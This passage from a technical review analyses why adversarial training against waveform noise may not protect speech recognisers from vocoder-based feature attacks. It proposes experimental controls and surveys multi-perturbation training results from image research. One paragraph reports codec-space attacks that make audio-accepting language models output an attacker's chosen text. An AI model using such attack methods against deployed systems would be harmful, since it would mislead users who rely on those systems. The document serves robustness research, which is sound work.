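The linear approximation shows how robustness to noise and to feature changes can separate. Let $g$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the rebuilt audio, and let the matrix $J_V$ describe how each audio sample depends on each feature. For a small feature budget $r$ and features $q = E(x)$,

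$$\max_{\|\delta\|_2 \le r} L\big(V(q+\delta)\big) \approx L\big(V(q)\big) + r\,\|J_V^\top g\|_2$$

Training on capped noise reduces the total size of the gradient $g$, but the reduction can be mainly in directions that the vocoder never produces. Suppose a recording has two samples and the vocoder can only move both by the same amount. If the gradient is (5, −3), noise capped at $\epsilon$ can raise the loss by 8$\epsilon$, and a vocoder change of size $s$ can raise it by 2$s$. If training changes the gradient to (1, 1), noise can raise the loss by only 2$\epsilon$, but the vocoder can still raise it by 2$s$, and $s$ can be many times larger than $\epsilon$.

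The 71% therefore doesn't show that the models fail within the budget they were trained on. Liao and colleagues could check this by clipping the difference between each attacked recording and its original to the training cap, adding it back to the original, and transcribing the result. A high WER would show that the models fail within the budget. A low WER would be inconclusive, because clipping may ruin an attack even when a direct search within the cap could find another that works. White-box PGD at the training budget would be the stronger test.

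The comparison also does not isolate the effect of dropping additive noise, because the feature attack both rebuilds the audio and searches in a general speech representation, while PGD does neither. Using that representation may explain much of the attack's success on other models. *Boosting the Transferability of Audio Adversarial Examples with Acoustic Representation Optimization* (2025) guides existing attacks with such representations and reports much better transfer between recognisers. A useful control would add capped noise to the waveform, chosen to change WavLM's features.

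Roh, Monteuuis and colleagues (2026), in *Codec-Robust Attacks on Audio LLMs*, came closer to isolating the effect of the kind of change. They compared waveform noise with changes inside a neural codec in attacks on language models that accept audio, using the same EOT over compression levels and matching the SNR. After Opus compression at 128 kilobits a second, the codec changes produced the attacker's text 88% of the time, while waveform noise did not exceed 26% at any compression level. The kind of change clearly mattered there, but the defence was compression, so the result may not carry over to adversarial training.

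### Training on several kinds of change

The obvious response is to add the feature attack to training, and image researchers have tried something similar. *Dual Manifold Adversarial Robustness* (Lin, Lau and colleagues, 2020) trained image classifiers on pixel noise of limited size, on changes to the internal code of an image generator, or on both. It tested each classifier with 50-step white-box attacks, which the speech experiment did not do.

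| Training attacks | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under pixel attack | Accuracy under generator attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.7% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Pixel noise | 73.3% | 38.9% | 7.2% |
| Generator changes | 78.1% | 0.3% | 27.5% |
| Both | 78.0% | 37.9% | 20.5% |

Training against pixel noise gave little or no protection against generator changes, and training against generator changes gave little or none against pixel noise. Training on both kept almost all the robustness to pixel noise and about three quarters of the robustness to generator changes, and it improved clean accuracy. The test images suited the method unusually well, because Lin and colleagues had rebuilt them with the generator so that it could produce every one exactly.

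Other combinations work less well. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019) tested 32 attacks of five types and found that training against one type could make a classifier more vulnerable to another. Tramèr and Boneh proved in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019) that such a trade-off must exist in a simple statistical model. A handwritten-digit classifier they trained on noise under three norms reached only about 50% robust accuracy, partly because of gradient masking.

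A more recent method, *Robust CurveMoE* (2026), combines several specialised networks and chooses between them for each image. On a 100-class image task, it classified 73.6% of clean images correctly. It classified 39.7% correctly under attacks in all three norms, compared with 37.5% for the best earlier method in its comparison. The attacks in this test all add limited noise to pixels, so even this stricter score doesn't measure robustness to the kind of changes a vocoder makes.

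*Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) trains image classifiers against changes that a neural network rates as visually small, instead of against a list of attack types. This is meant to cover attacks that nobody has thought of yet. A speech version would need a measure of how different two recordings sound, and training would miss any change that the measure wrongly rated as large.

*Adversarial defense for deep speaker recognition using hybrid adversarial training* (Pal, Jati and colleagues, 2020) varied the attacker's loss but capped the change to each audio sample at 0.002. One loss pushed apart the network's outputs for clean and attacked recordings without using the speaker's identity. Under 40 steps of PGD, a model trained on this loss alone was right 53.2% of the time, compared with 75.6% after ordinary PGD training and 78.8% after training on three losses combined. Varying the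 loss can improve the search for attacks within the cap, but the model still trains only on small noise added to the waveform.

Qi and colleagues' phoneme-space training comes closer to the feature attack, but it never converts its noise into sound. No published work appears to have trained a recogniser on attacks rebuilt by a vocoder, though the computation should be manageable. Liao and colleagues' attack took about ten seconds per recording for 50 steps, so ten steps would take about two seconds. Attacking each of the roughly 28,500 recordings in 100 hours of LibriSpeech once would then take about 16 hours on their graphics card, or perhaps a day because the training recordings are longer. The resulting model would also need testing with a different encoder and vocoder, in case it had learned only to resist the artefacts of the pair used in training.
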